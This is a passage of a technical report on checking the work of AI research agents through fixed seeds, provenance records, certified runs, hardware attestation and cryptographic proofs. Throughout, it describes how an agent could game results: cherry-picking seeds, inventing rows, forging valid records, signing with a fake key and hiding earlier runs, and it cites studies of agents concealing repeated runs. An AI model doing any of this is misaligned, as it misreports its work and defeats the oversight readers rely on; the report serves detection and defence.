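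The seed can make a large difference, especially with methods that split the data at random. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, measured this using data from published economics studies. One study of 890 Indian trainees estimated how giving some of them information about jobs affected their employment. Across random splits, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0.094 to 0.131. The width of that range is 68% of the typical standard error, and the split alone could determine whether the effect was significant. In another data set, on election candidates in Sierra Leone, an algorithm selected which of 48 characteristics to include in a model. It most often selected either 14 characteristics or none, each in more than a fifth of the splits.

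Machine-learning results can be just as sensitive. The accuracy score of *CRISPR-MFH*, a model that predicts unintended cuts in gene editing, ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 depending on the seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, repeated a control measurement of 36.05% with eight more seeds. The original was the highest of the nine, and the others averaged 8%. On a second model, though, the original seed had given the median result. Some estimates hardly change. In *To Adopt or Not to Adopt* (2026), on the euro's effect on trade, 20 seeds gave estimates between 0.193 and 0.221, well within the margin of error.

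Researchers can end up with a lucky seed without meaning to deceive anyone. For *Enhancing accessibility*, a study of software that answers questions about eye scans, the researchers tried five seeds, reported all five results and openly kept the most accurate seed for their later experiments. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) points out that people may search for a lucky seed inadvertently, by adjusting a model and rerunning it. An agent that edits its script until the output looks right does much the same. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) reviewed 85 papers on language processing and judged that more than half used seeds in risky ways. Bethard counts fixing a single seed for replicability among the risky practices.

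### Deriving the seeds

The remedy is to take the choice away from the agent. Bennett's group already computes its seeds from a hash of the data set's name, so that readers don't wonder where a number came from. That is enough among people who trust one another, but an agent could rename the data set and get a new seed. A stronger rule computes the seed of branch i as

$$s_i = H(M \,\|\, i \,\|\, R)$$

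where M is the manifest's hash, i is the branch identifier and R is a public random value that appears after the manifest's registration. The identifier gives each branch its own seed. The manifest's hash ties the seeds to the plan, but it isn't sufficient alone, because adding a single space to the manifest would produce 192 new seeds. An agent could try hundreds of such versions in private and register the one with the best results. Including R prevents this, since nobody can compute a seed until the plan is public.

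The manifest has to name the beacon value in advance and state how to shorten the hash to a number that the software accepts. It also needs to include the hash of the code, because otherwise the agent could keep the official seed and still change the draws by adding a line that uses up one random number before the bootstrap starts. A reader can then quickly recompute all 192 seeds and compare them with the log. This procedure requires a short wait for the beacon. A second beacon value, named when the agent commits to its results, can then select the branches for the spot check.

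A derived seed can still be lucky or unlucky, so it also helps to make the results depend less on the seed. Ritzwoller and Romano average the estimate over many random splits and stop once two independent runs would be unlikely to differ by more than a chosen amount. For the Indian job programme, keeping that difference below 0.005 in 95% of cases would take roughly 40 repetitions, if the estimates follow a bell curve. Williams and Schuler's method averages many models, each fitted to part of the data, and adds models until the result is stable. Averaging multiplies the computing time of a branch, though Williams and Schuler report that their method takes only slightly more computing time than standard practice. As Ritzwoller and Romano acknowledge, a determined researcher could still repeat the averaged analysis until a better number appeared, but the results would vary so little that this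 would take far longer.

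## Provenance standards for describing runs

A script that compares a report with its log has to be written for that log's layout. One team might record a crashed branch as an exit status of 1 in a text file, another as an empty row in a spreadsheet and a third as a missing folder. A reader who wants to check all three multiverses has to write three scripts, but could use a single script if the teams described their runs in a shared format.

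These shared formats describe provenance. *Prov-dm*, the data model behind the main standard, defines provenance as information about the things, steps and people involved in producing a piece of data, which readers can use to judge how far to trust the data.

### Entities, activities and agents

The main standard, PROV, comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which also sets technical standards for web pages. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) sets out a vocabulary with three basic terms:

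- An *entity* is a thing, such as a data file, a script or an estimate.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. One run of a branch is an activity.
- An *agent* is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity. In the tutoring study, the school authority would count as an agent, and so would the AI research agent.

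Two relations connect activities with entities. *Used* links an activity to an entity it took as input, and *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it. For example, attempt 1 at branch F2-O1-C3-E4 *used* the pupils' records, and a results file *wasGeneratedBy* that attempt. Many such statements form a graph, a network of linked items that software can follow from any result back to the original data.

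W3C's example is a bar chart of crime figures. Derek, who works for a newspaper, combines government crime data with a list of regions and then draws the chart. A reader who doubts the chart can follow the links back through the combined figures to the government data, and can see that Derek carried out both steps on the newspaper's behalf.

*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "prospective" provenance, the plan of what should run, from "retrospective" provenance, the record of what ran. In the tutoring study, the manifest is the plan and the execution log is the record.

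PROV has a term for a plan but doesn't specify what one should contain, so several groups have extended it to describe workflows, which are analyses divided into steps that software runs in order. But these extensions differ in their assumptions and level of detail, and Leo and colleagues note that usually only one workflow system supports each.

### Workflow Run RO-Crate

Leo and colleagues built their alternative on RO-Crate, a format for packaging research files. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (Soiland-Reyes, Sefton and colleagues, 2021) explains that a crate is a folder with one metadata file that describes the contents and how they relate to one another. The metadata can also link to files stored elsewhere, so the tutoring team could publish its crate and keep the pupils' records on a server that only approved readers can access.

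A basic crate needs little more than a name, a description, a date and a licence, which isn't enough to check a multiverse. Workflow Run RO-Crate adds three sets of rules, called profiles, for describing runs:

| Profile | What it describes | In the tutoring study |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | runs of one or more programs, with or without a formal workflow | 192 runs of the script, each with its inputs and outputs |
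| Workflow Run Crate | one run of a predefined workflow, treated as a whole | a single run that turned the pupils' records into a table |
| Provenance Run Crate | a workflow run and every step inside it | the 192 planned branches and the run or runs of each |

Provenance Run Crate suits a multiverse best because it contains both the plan and the individual runs. Workflow Run Crate leaves out the individual steps, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether a branch was missing.

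The most detailed profile grew out of CWLProv, an earlier format for workflows written in the Common Workflow Language. At least a dozen workflow systems have adopted that language, but only one program, cwltool, supported CWLProv. Leo and colleagues suspect that CWLProv was too hard to implement, because it required details of every step and didn't suit systems that decide their steps while running. Readers also had to open the workflow file to reconstruct the full plan. The new profiles let developers start with a simple description and add detail later. On a checklist of 20 kinds of information, the new format's metadata covered 13 at least partly, compared with eight for CWLProv's. Leo and colleagues also published a table for translating between the new format's terms and PROV's.

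By July 2024, six workflow systems could produce these crates: Galaxy, COMPSs, StreamFlow, WfExS-backend, Sapporo and Autosubmit. Only StreamFlow used the most detailed profile. A separate toolkit, runcrate, converts CWLProv records to that profile. *Design and Application of Provenance within Distributed Workflow Management Systems* (Ellerm, Adams and colleagues, 2025) extends the profile to Globus Flows, which runs steps at different institutions and by itself logs only their status. Each machine writes a small crate for its own step, and a central service joins the crates by matching task identifiers. This method could help an agent that runs its branches across rented cloud machines.

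Most analyses still run without any of this. Ellerm and colleagues count more than 300 workflow systems, but a research agent's harness often isn't one of them. Its developers would have to write the crate themselves, though the Python library ro-crate-py does much of the formatting.

The contents vary even among systems that support the format. COMPSs builds its workflow while the program runs, so its crates contain no plan made before the run. Autosubmit doesn't track inputs and outputs, so its users have to describe them by hand. For a multiverse, the harness should copy the plan from the registered manifest and fill in the rest from its own log.

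Leo and colleagues tested whether crates from different systems are comparable by running the same workflow, which looks for cancer in images of prostate tissue, on cwltool and StreamFlow. The two crates differed only in minor details, and runcrate could rerun the analysis from either one. For the rerun to work, the crate also had to include the image files' original names, because both systems had renamed the files after their hashes and the image software required a file and its accompanying folder to have the same name.

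### The tutoring study as a graph

The tutoring study translates into the two vocabularies as follows:

| In the study | PROV | Provenance Run Crate |
|---|---|---|
| the manifest | a plan, which is a type of entity | the workflow |
| one planned branch | an entity that belongs to the plan | a step |
| one attempt at a branch | an activity | an action |
| pupils' records, script, option values, environment, seed | entities that the activity *used* | mostly the action's inputs; the script is its "instrument" |
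| results file with the estimate and p-value | an entity that *wasGeneratedBy* the activity | the action's result |
| whoever ran the branch | an agent | a person or an organisation |

If every branch runs once, the graph has 192 activities, 960 *used* links (five for each run) and 192 *wasGeneratedBy* links. Each activity also needs a link to its planned branch.

That last link is easy to lose because workflow languages often let one step run repeatedly over a list of settings. If the tutoring plan consists of a single step, "run the branch", and a list of 192 settings, the crate will contain one planned step with many runs. If someone shortened the list to 128 settings, the crate would look just as complete. Each branch should therefore be a separate step, with its identifier from the manifest.

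A reader can then run three main queries.

To check that every planned branch has exactly one completed activity, the software finds the activities linked to each branch in the manifest and counts those that finished. In an honest run without crashes, the count is one for all 192 branches. If 12 branches crashed, each has a count of zero and a failed activity that explains it. If the agent reran 20 branches until they supported the claim, those 20 have about 110 completed activities in total. The query should also list unfinished activities, to expose runs that the agent stopped early.

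To check that every reported number traces to one completed activity, the software follows the links from each number back to a results file and then to the run that produced it. The run's identifier has to match the label in the report. If the agent invented 42 rows, the software will find no run for them. This works only if each reported number is its own entity. If the graph shows only that a script used all the results files and generated one table, every number in the table, including any invented one, traces to every run.

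A query for activities that lack a planned branch returns analyses that the agent added, such as runs with a fourth outcome measure. It also returns legitimate steps like cleaning the data and making the table, so the manifest should list those too.

Reversing the second query is just as useful. If the agent ran all 192 branches and reported 128, the reversed query will return 64 completed activities that no reported number traces to. Other simple queries can find activities that started before the manifest existed or used a different version of the data. None of these queries will detect the 48 mislabelled branches if the script ignored its settings.

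SPARQL, a standard query language for such graphs, can express all of these queries. Leo and colleagues give a short example that lists every action in a crate with its software and its start and end times, whichever system produced the crate. The query treats the times as optional because the format doesn't require them. A crate can therefore be valid and still lack information that the reader needs. A stricter profile for multiverses could fix this by requiring times, outcomes, attempt numbers, seeds and hashes. Five Safes RO-Crate is a precedent, as it adds rules for analysing confidential health data in the UK. Each request must refer to an approved workflow, and the crate then goes through several checks before its release.

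### Finding where a rerun diverged

When a rerun gives a different result, comparing the two runs' provenance graphs can show where the difference began. *Provenance and data differencing for workflow reproducibility analysis* (Missier, Woodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an algorithm, PDIFF, that makes this comparison. It works backwards from the final outputs through both graphs in parallel, comparing each file and step with its counterpart and listing the mismatches.

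Suppose the harness recorded branch F2-O1-C3-E4 as four steps: filtering the pupils, preparing the controls, computing the weights and estimating the effect. A rerun then gives a different p-value. PDIFF finds that the p-values and weights differ but the prepared controls are identical, so the divergence must have begun in the weighting step. If the graph also includes software versions, the reader may see that somebody had updated the weighting package.

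If one run contains a step that the other lacks, PDIFF records the mismatch and searches further back for the nearest step the two runs share. It can also rule out changes that didn't affect the output. In one of Missier and colleagues' examples, two of the three inputs differed in the second run. One of these changes did not alter the next intermediate result, so PDIFF identified the other change as the cause of the different output.

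PDIFF works only if both runs finish, and Missier and colleagues don't guarantee that it will correctly identify every difference in structure. If the two workflows have too little in common, it reports only that it found no matching step. To save space, their system kept hashes of the intermediate files instead of the files, so a tiny rounding difference in the first step could make every later file look different. When the files are kept, PDIFF can use a comparison suited to the type of data and ignore small differences. A harness should therefore save the intermediate files of any branch that a reader might need to investigate. It should also record the steps within each branch, since a graph with one activity per branch can show only that the inputs matched and the outputs didn't.

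Readers can make the same comparison between two branches of one multiverse. F2-O1-C3-E4 and F2-O1-C4-E4 differ only in their controls, so both should contain the same pupils after filtering. If the filtered files differ, one branch probably applied the wrong filter.

### Recording prompts, responses and tool calls

The graph so far describes the analysis but not the AI agent's reasons for running it. If the agent ran a branch twice, the messages between the runs may show whether it was responding to an error or to a disappointing p-value.

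*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover such messages. Each use of a tool by an AI agent and each call to a language model is an activity, while prompts and responses are entities. The graph also includes the model's name, provider and settings. All of this is in the same graph as the data and the ordinary steps, so a reader can trace a decision back to its prompt and forward to the results it affected.

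Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one and a language model chooses between them. Each choice influences later ones, so a single error can spread through the whole part. If the choice at layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can use the provenance record to retrieve the prompt and response that led to it and list the later decisions that depended on it. The team demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates the printer's because the live connection was still under development, and they didn't measure how often the record omits something.

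A programmer captures the messages by marking each tool in the agent's code and wrapping each language model in recording software. If the programmer forgets to wrap a model, its calls won't appear in the graph. Brueckner and colleagues point out that this puts the recording inside the agent's own program, which is weaker than having the harness write the log.

Prompts and responses don't cover every decision a model makes. Suppose the tutoring study used a trained classifier to discard implausible test scores. There would be no prompt to record, but readers would still need the classifier's version, its input and the cutoff for discarding a score. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues for a more general record that includes these details, and notes that PROV-AGENT mainly serves agents built on large general-purpose models.

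An agent's stated reasons also deserve less trust than the record of what it ran. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats links that the agent only declares as the weakest in the graph. A model may cite a passage it never used or give a reason that had no effect on its choice. If the tutoring agent writes that it reran a branch because of a memory error, the reader should check the log for the error.

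No common scheme for recording agent runs existed in 2026. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that the systems record different things in different ways. The closest thing to a shared vocabulary is from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity. It defines common names for details such as the model, the type of operation and the amount of text processed. But its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reported in November that the conventions as a whole still had that status. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the conventions don't require enough information to reconstruct what the agent was working with, and that one system's record may not be replayable in another.

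Some tools support several formats. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, lists OpenTelemetry's conventions and PROV export as working and RO-Crate support as experimental. The lack of a common scheme is less serious for multiverses than it might seem, because the three main queries need only the plan, the runs and the results, which PROV and RO-Crate already cover. A team can attach the agent's messages in whatever format it has.

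### Valid records that are false

A research agent that can write analysis code can also write a valid crate without running any analyses. In a few seconds, it could produce a metadata file with 192 planned branches, 192 completed activities at plausible times and 192 sets of results, and all three queries would pass. It could just as easily delete the 64 reading branches from both the plan and the record. A format validator can confirm that every activity has a start time, but not that the activity took place.

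PROV, W3C's provenance vocabulary, lets a record name its author through a *bundle*, a set of provenance statements that can have provenance of its own. A graph can therefore state that the harness wrote it, but anyone who can edit the rest of the file can edit that statement too. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or tamper protection in the descriptions of the agent-recording systems they compared, and conclude that such a record is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it.

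The harness should therefore generate the graph from its protected log, so the reader can check each activity in the graph against a log entry. The team or an outside party can also sign the finished crate.

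## Certifying the original run when readers cannot repeat it

A reader who wants to rerun a branch needs the data and a suitable computer. If the school authority in the tutoring study refused to release the pupils' records, outsiders would have the manifest, the code, the log and 192 reported results, but could not recompute any of the results.

Restricted data are a common obstacle. Lars Vilhuber's team checks the data and code behind articles in the journals of the American Economic Association (AEA). Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that 62% of the 384 papers the team assessed in 2025 used data with access restrictions. The team got private access to the data for 45% of these papers but could not obtain the data for the other 130 or so, about a third of all the papers it assessed.

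Data can also change or disappear. Vilhuber's examples include a commercial language model that its provider later withdraws. Other analyses need computers that only authorised users can access.

Researchers at several American universities are developing TRACE (Transparency Certified), an alternative to rerunning. TRACE's *Motivation* describes certifying the original run while it happens, so that readers can rely on a signed record of it.

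### How TRACE certifies a run

The certificate comes from whoever operates the computing system, because TRACE does not let researchers certify themselves. Li, McPhillips and colleagues (2025), in *TROV*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. The operator publishes a certificate for the system. It states what the system can record or prevent, such as network access, and identifies the key that the system signs with.
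2. Before the run, the system lists every file the analysis can reach, with its hash.
3. The system runs the analysis under the stated conditions.
4. The system lists the files again. Any file that appears only in the second list came from the run, provided nothing else could write to the folder.
5. The system puts the lists, the conditions and any recorded run times into a declaration and signs it. A separate timestamping authority then confirms when the signature existed.

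The published package can contain only the declaration and its signature, so confidential data can stay with the operator. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a small analysis of drought records that has three steps and six files. Their package leaves out the original data file, but a reader can download it from a US government website and check its hash to confirm that it is the same file.

In TRACE, a "system" can be a computing platform, a special queue on a shared cluster, or a documented procedure that people carry out by hand. SIVACOR, the project's reference system, is already in use, and Vilhuber, who helps to develop TRACE, estimates that 20–40% of AEA submissions could go through it.

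### Checking a claim against the system's capabilities

The declaration uses the Transparent Research Object Vocabulary (TROV). PROV describes which run produced which file, and TROV adds the grounds for believing that record. A claim about the package must point to a condition of the run, which must point to a capability in the operator's certificate.

In an example from TRACE's *TRO Declaration Format*, the package claims to include all the input data. The support for this claim is that the run had no internet access, and the support for that is the system's ability to cut the connection. If the certificate lists no such ability, software can flag the claim as unsupported. For the tutoring study, a reader might want these claims:

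| Claim about the package | Condition of the run | Capability of the system |
|---|---|---|
| It includes all the input data | The run had no internet access | The system can cut the connection |
| The submitted code alone produced the results | Nobody intervened during the run | The system can lock the authors out |
| It covers the whole manifest | Each listed branch ran exactly once | The system can start branches from a registered manifest |

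Only the first row uses terms that already have an agreed definition. According to TRACE's *TROV Vocabulary Reference*, the current draft defines two conditions of a run, both about internet access, and one claim about a package. A capability for locking authors out is under discussion. An operator would have to define its own terms for the third row, which TRACE's *TROV Extension Guide* permits. TRACE plans a stable version for June 2027, according to its *TROV Versioning and Roadmap*.

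This check compares the operator's claims with the operator's own description of its system, so it cannot show that anyone cut the connection. Li and colleagues point out that one system may isolate a run automatically, another may monitor it for connections, and a third may only confirm that the user switched the network off. All three could use the same label, so a reader has to find out how the operator enforces each condition.

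### The tutoring study on a certified system

Suppose an independent data centre holds the pupils' records. The agent develops its script on made-up records with the same columns, then submits the script, the manifest and the container. The centre lists the files, cuts the network connection, runs the 192 branches and signs the package. Readers receive everything except the records.

Readers can still compare the results files with the manifest and the code with the labels. Inventing results also becomes harder, because 42 finished results files that the agent put in the folder beforehand would appear in the first list of files, and made-up numbers that its script printed would appear in the code.

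Like a harness's log, the package shows how many times the script ran each branch only if the centre supervises each branch as a separate run. Li and colleagues expect most packages to describe a sequence of smaller runs anyway, because splitting the work narrows down the files a result could depend on.

The centre may also have to withhold some results. For example, a branch that compares very few pupils could reveal something about one of them. TRACE suggests that readers ask whether a system can omit outputs and, if so, whether it keeps them for an authorised third party. In a multiverse, a withheld branch should keep its row and the hash of its results file, just as a failed branch keeps its row and error message. Otherwise, confidentiality could be an excuse for dropping unsupportive results.

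### Asking someone with access to rerun the code

Journals already use an older method, in which a person with access to the data reruns the authors' code. Vilhuber's team at the AEA does this for about 400 articles a year. The AEA Data Editor's page *Impacts of AEA Data Editing* lists 2,791 manuscripts handled and 4,470 reports written. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training, and 201 have taken part so far. According to the page, the association is expected to cut the budget.

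Outside agencies offer the same service. One is cascad, a French non-profit that Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded in 2019. For confidential French data, it works with CASD, a public centre that gives researchers secure access. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* explains that a cascad reviewer gets a virtual machine containing the data and the code, but only during the check. The check takes 15 to 30 days and costs €500. CASD pays for the virtual machine the first time and charges €2,000 for each later certification on the same project. CODECHECK, an open initiative, also has someone other than the authors run the code and publish a certificate.

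*The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (Pérignon, 2024) cites a calculation that verification at 12 leading economics journals would cost an average of $763 per paper if each journal had its own team and $330 if they shared one. At these prices, checking a finished multiverse is affordable, but rechecking one whose grid an agent revises every week would soon become expensive.

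Human verifiers have handled large analyses. Cascad reran the code of the 168 finance teams, whose data set contained 720 million transactions. Pérignon reports that, apart from getting access to restricted data, the hardest and slowest part is rebuilding the authors' software environment.

Readers have to trust the verifier's honesty and competence. Vilhuber notes that existing services rarely let them find out whether the authors helped, whether the code had internet access or whether the verifier changed it. A verifier could use TRACE to record these details. Combining a second run with a TRACE record would be stronger than using either alone, because the second run can expose a dependence on leftover files that a faithful record of the first run would only document.

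### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets readers rely on a signature from the hardware instead of the operator's word. The analysis runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs there. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that should be impossible to extract. A reader checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the published program.

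Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Attestable Audits* to certify safety and performance tests of an AI model. The developer encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the test, and only the sealed environment can decrypt them. The environment runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, test code and questions. In their trial, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

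Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU, so the certified run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's, which excludes the sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support attestation to reduce the overhead to about five times.

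A grid of ordinary regressions doesn't need a GPU, so it would avoid most of this cost. The sealed environment generated text about 10% more slowly than the ordinary processor. If the tutoring branches slowed by the same proportion, all 192 would take about two and a half hours and cost roughly a dollar at the trial's price of $0.38 an hour.

Memory limits can force a change in the analysis. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed environment, so the attestation is valid only for the compressed version. That version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU.

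The reader must trust the hardware's manufacturer. In this trial that was Amazon, which also owns the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such environments. They suggest running the same test on different manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of the systems could then leak the confidential files.

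Attestation also cannot detect a bad analysis. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) warns that if the criteria for scoring grant proposals are flawed, attestation proves only that they were applied consistently. Similarly, a tutoring script that leaves out its controls would receive a valid attestation.

### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the reader doesn't need to trust the operator or the manufacturer. The software that produces the proof turns the calculation into a large set of equations and shows that it has values that satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof far faster than they could repeat the calculation, and producing a valid proof of a false result is practically impossible. A "zero-knowledge" proof also keeps the data secret. The reader still has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, and needs a hash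 or similar commitment that fixes which data and program the proof covers.

The main obstacle is computing time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is about proofs that a company ran the language model it advertises. The most efficient earlier system Song knows of takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to prove a response as an eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt. That system also proves a whole-number approximation of the model, which rounds differently from the real model, so an honest company may be unable to prove its own answer.

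Song's system runs the model normally, records its intermediate values, and then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct, allowing for rounding. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, one proof took 450 seconds on a GPU. An ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about ten milliseconds. Song's tests on models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters were more limited. The argument that this fast version keeps its inputs secret is also unfinished, which matters if the inputs are pupils' records.

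Because the check covers only a sample, a company could skip just under half of the computation at the default setting and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. A multiverse would need a much stricter rule than the default, since an agent that invents 42 of 192 rows has skipped only 22% of the branches. Proving each branch separately would solve this. A regression on 5,000 pupils involves far less arithmetic than running a language model, but somebody would first have to rewrite every estimator in a form that the proof software can handle.

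In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) study a different kind of proof, which readers check against their own data. Suppose an analyst asks k questions of a data set, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. To answer them all reliably, the analyst needs a sample that grows roughly with √k. Ngo and Kim prove that a reader can check the published answers with a sample that grows only with log k. A smaller school authority could, in principle, use this to check whether the tutoring results hold for its own pupils. But the check would not show whether the agent reported its runs faithfully, because an invented answer that happened to be accurate would pass.

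### Whether the signer gains from the result

TRACE asks readers to trust the operator instead of the researcher, which helps only if the operator has no stake in the result. Song objects to signed receipts because they are "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That objection applies to a company that sells a research agent, runs the servers and signs the packages, since it wants its agent's work to look good. It also applies to a school authority that certifies the evaluation of the tutoring programme it paid for.

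Vilhuber replies that data centres have no stake in any particular paper, and that organisations that sign packages have a strong incentive to be honest because their credibility depends on it. The first argument is more convincing, because reputation deters only cheating that others can discover, and hardly anyone can rerun an analysis on data the signer controls. Occasional reruns by an accredited outsider, such as a cascad reviewer, would make discovery more likely.

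Vilhuber expects universities to certify runs on their own clusters and so lend credibility to their researchers. But a university benefits when its researchers publish striking results, so it has a conflict of interest. An operator can reduce this conflict by having software enforce the conditions, so that no employee can make an exception for a colleague.

Fees can also create a conflict of interest. Researchers who request a check before submitting to a journal would normally pay the verifier, and a verifier that depends on their fees has a reason to be lenient. For compulsory checks, Pérignon proposes that journals and research funders share the cost. When cascad works for a journal, the journal's data editor decides whether the paper has passed.

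Readers also need to confirm who the signer is. An agent could create a key, label it with the name of a respected data centre and sign its own package. The signature would match the key inside the package, and every internal check would pass. TRACE's *TRO Packages* states, "The package alone cannot prove who signed it." Readers have to get the centre's key from somewhere else, such as its website, or rely on a certificate authority that has verified the centre's identity.

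### What a signature says about other runs

Even an honest, independent operator vouches only for the packages it signs. TRACE lets a system run dozens of analyses a week and sign some of them later, after the researchers have chosen which to publish. This saves effort on exploratory work, but it also lets an agent run the same grid ten times and request a signature for the version with the most favorable results. The timestamp wouldn't reveal this, because it records when the package was signed.

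Signing the whole grid as a single package is much safer than signing each branch separately, because it limits how much the agent can gain by rerunning the analysis and choosing the best result. Take the 20 borderline branches from the earlier example, each of which supports the claim in a little over a fifth of runs. In one run of the grid, about four of them would support the claim, and in the best of ten runs, about seven would. If the operator signed each branch separately, the agent could choose the best of ten attempts for every branch, and about 18 of the 20 would support the claim.

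A better rule would require the operator to sign and publish a record of every run that used the project's data, including failed runs. A data centre would be well placed to do this because it already controls access to the data. TRACE doesn't require such a record, and Vilhuber says that certification cannot confirm that a package is complete.

Attestation has the same gap, since an operator can run a sealed environment many times and publish only one result. But Schnabl and colleagues' design would let the data owner count the runs. Each environment starts empty and creates a new key, and the owner must encrypt the data for that key before the analysis can begin. To run the tutoring grid in ten separate environments, the agent would have to ask the school authority for the records ten times. A cryptographic proof doesn't provide this count, because it shows that a result follows from the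 data and the program but not how many other results the agent computed first.

Both the data centre's record and the school authority's count are complete only if the agent has no other copy of the pupils' records.

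## Runs that never enter the record

Suppose the tutoring plan excludes pupils who are "often absent", which could reasonably mean missing either 10% or 20% of lessons. Before registering anything, the agent runs all 192 branches under each definition. With the 10% definition, 48 branches (25%) support the claim, and with the 20% definition, 63 (32.8%) do. The agent then registers a manifest with the 20% definition, runs the grid again with full logging, and reports that 32.8% of the branches support the claim.

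The manifest, log and hashes would all match the report, and anyone who reran the branches would get the same 63 supportive results. But the record omits 384 earlier runs, and without them nobody can tell that the agent chose the definition because of the results it gave. Fixed rules for choosing seeds wouldn't help, because the agent selected a definition, not a seed.

### Why files cannot rule out earlier runs

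An honest agent could have chosen the 20% definition from the start, because the education ministry uses it, and run the grid once. It could hand over exactly the same files as this agent, with the same hashes and signatures, so no test that examines only those files can tell the two apart. Timestamps don't help, since they show only that the manifest existed by a certain time. A system certificate doesn't help either, since it covers only the runs that the operator signed.

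A log can show that a run happened, but it can rule out other runs only if the reader has good reason to believe that every run had to go through it. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from something that differs between an agent that logged every run and one that left some out, such as when each got the data, how much computing time each used, or how each behaves when someone reruns it.

### How strongly agents select

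Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured what searching for a good result does to an agent's findings. They simulated 100 data sets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on anything. They asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the date, the participants and the control variables. An analysis chosen in advance would be significant in about 5% of such data sets. The agents did much "better":

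| Agent | Reports with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, which a reader can't detect by checking the code. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on fresh data with no effects, the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, so faulty code wasn't the cause.

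The request invited exploration, so these rates don't show how often agents hide a search. The evidence on that is mixed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they were aware of it. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reviewed all the raw model calls and code from its two case studies and found no hidden experiments. The agents in those studies started with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results.

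A registered plan is also a poor guide to how much an agent will run. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same question about immigration and support for social policy, 20 times each. Claude Code delivered 2.6 times as many specifications as its plans implied, and Codex about as many as planned. Human teams given the same question had delivered 1.8 times as many as their plans implied. The extra specifications were in the output, so the researchers could at least count them.

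### Releasing the data after the plan

Withholding the test scores until the agent registers its manifest would prevent the earlier runs, but the agent needs some data to write working code.

Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis*, propose a compromise in which the data's owner first releases a random subset, say 1,000 of 10,000 participants. The researchers explore it as much as they like, write a script and register the script with its output. The owner then releases the rest.

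The final analysis should exclude the subset used to choose it, or some of the selection bias will remain. Suppose the tutoring programme has no effect, but the agent picks an analysis because its estimate for the first 500 pupils is 2.5 standard errors above zero. The chance of a significant positive result for all 5,000 pupils is then about 11% instead of 2.5%. Using only the other 4,500 brings the chance back to 2.5% but reduces the sample by a tenth.

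Another option is to release all the data in scrambled form. According to *Open research practices*, physicists widely use this method, called blind analysis, and analyse the true data only after settling the whole procedure. Thibault and colleagues cite an experiment in which half of 120 teams wrote a plan in words and the other half wrote a script using data with the key variables shuffled. The two methods took about the same effort, but the teams with shuffled data departed from their plans less often.

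Delayed release works only once for each data set, because the researchers have then seen all the data. In Thibault and colleagues' scheme, nobody checks what the researchers run on the full data, though the registered script stays public and readers can compare it with the final paper. The data's owner also has to know who already has a copy. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* suggests that archives record each access to a data set, so that authors can show they registered their plans before getting the data. These records can't cover copies that researchers pass to each other.

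### Gateways that record every analysis

A gateway, like the data centre in the certified version of the tutoring study, runs researchers' code without handing over the data, so it also works for repeated use. In the opening example, the authority's gateway would show 576 branch runs instead of 192, and the first 384 would come before the manifest.

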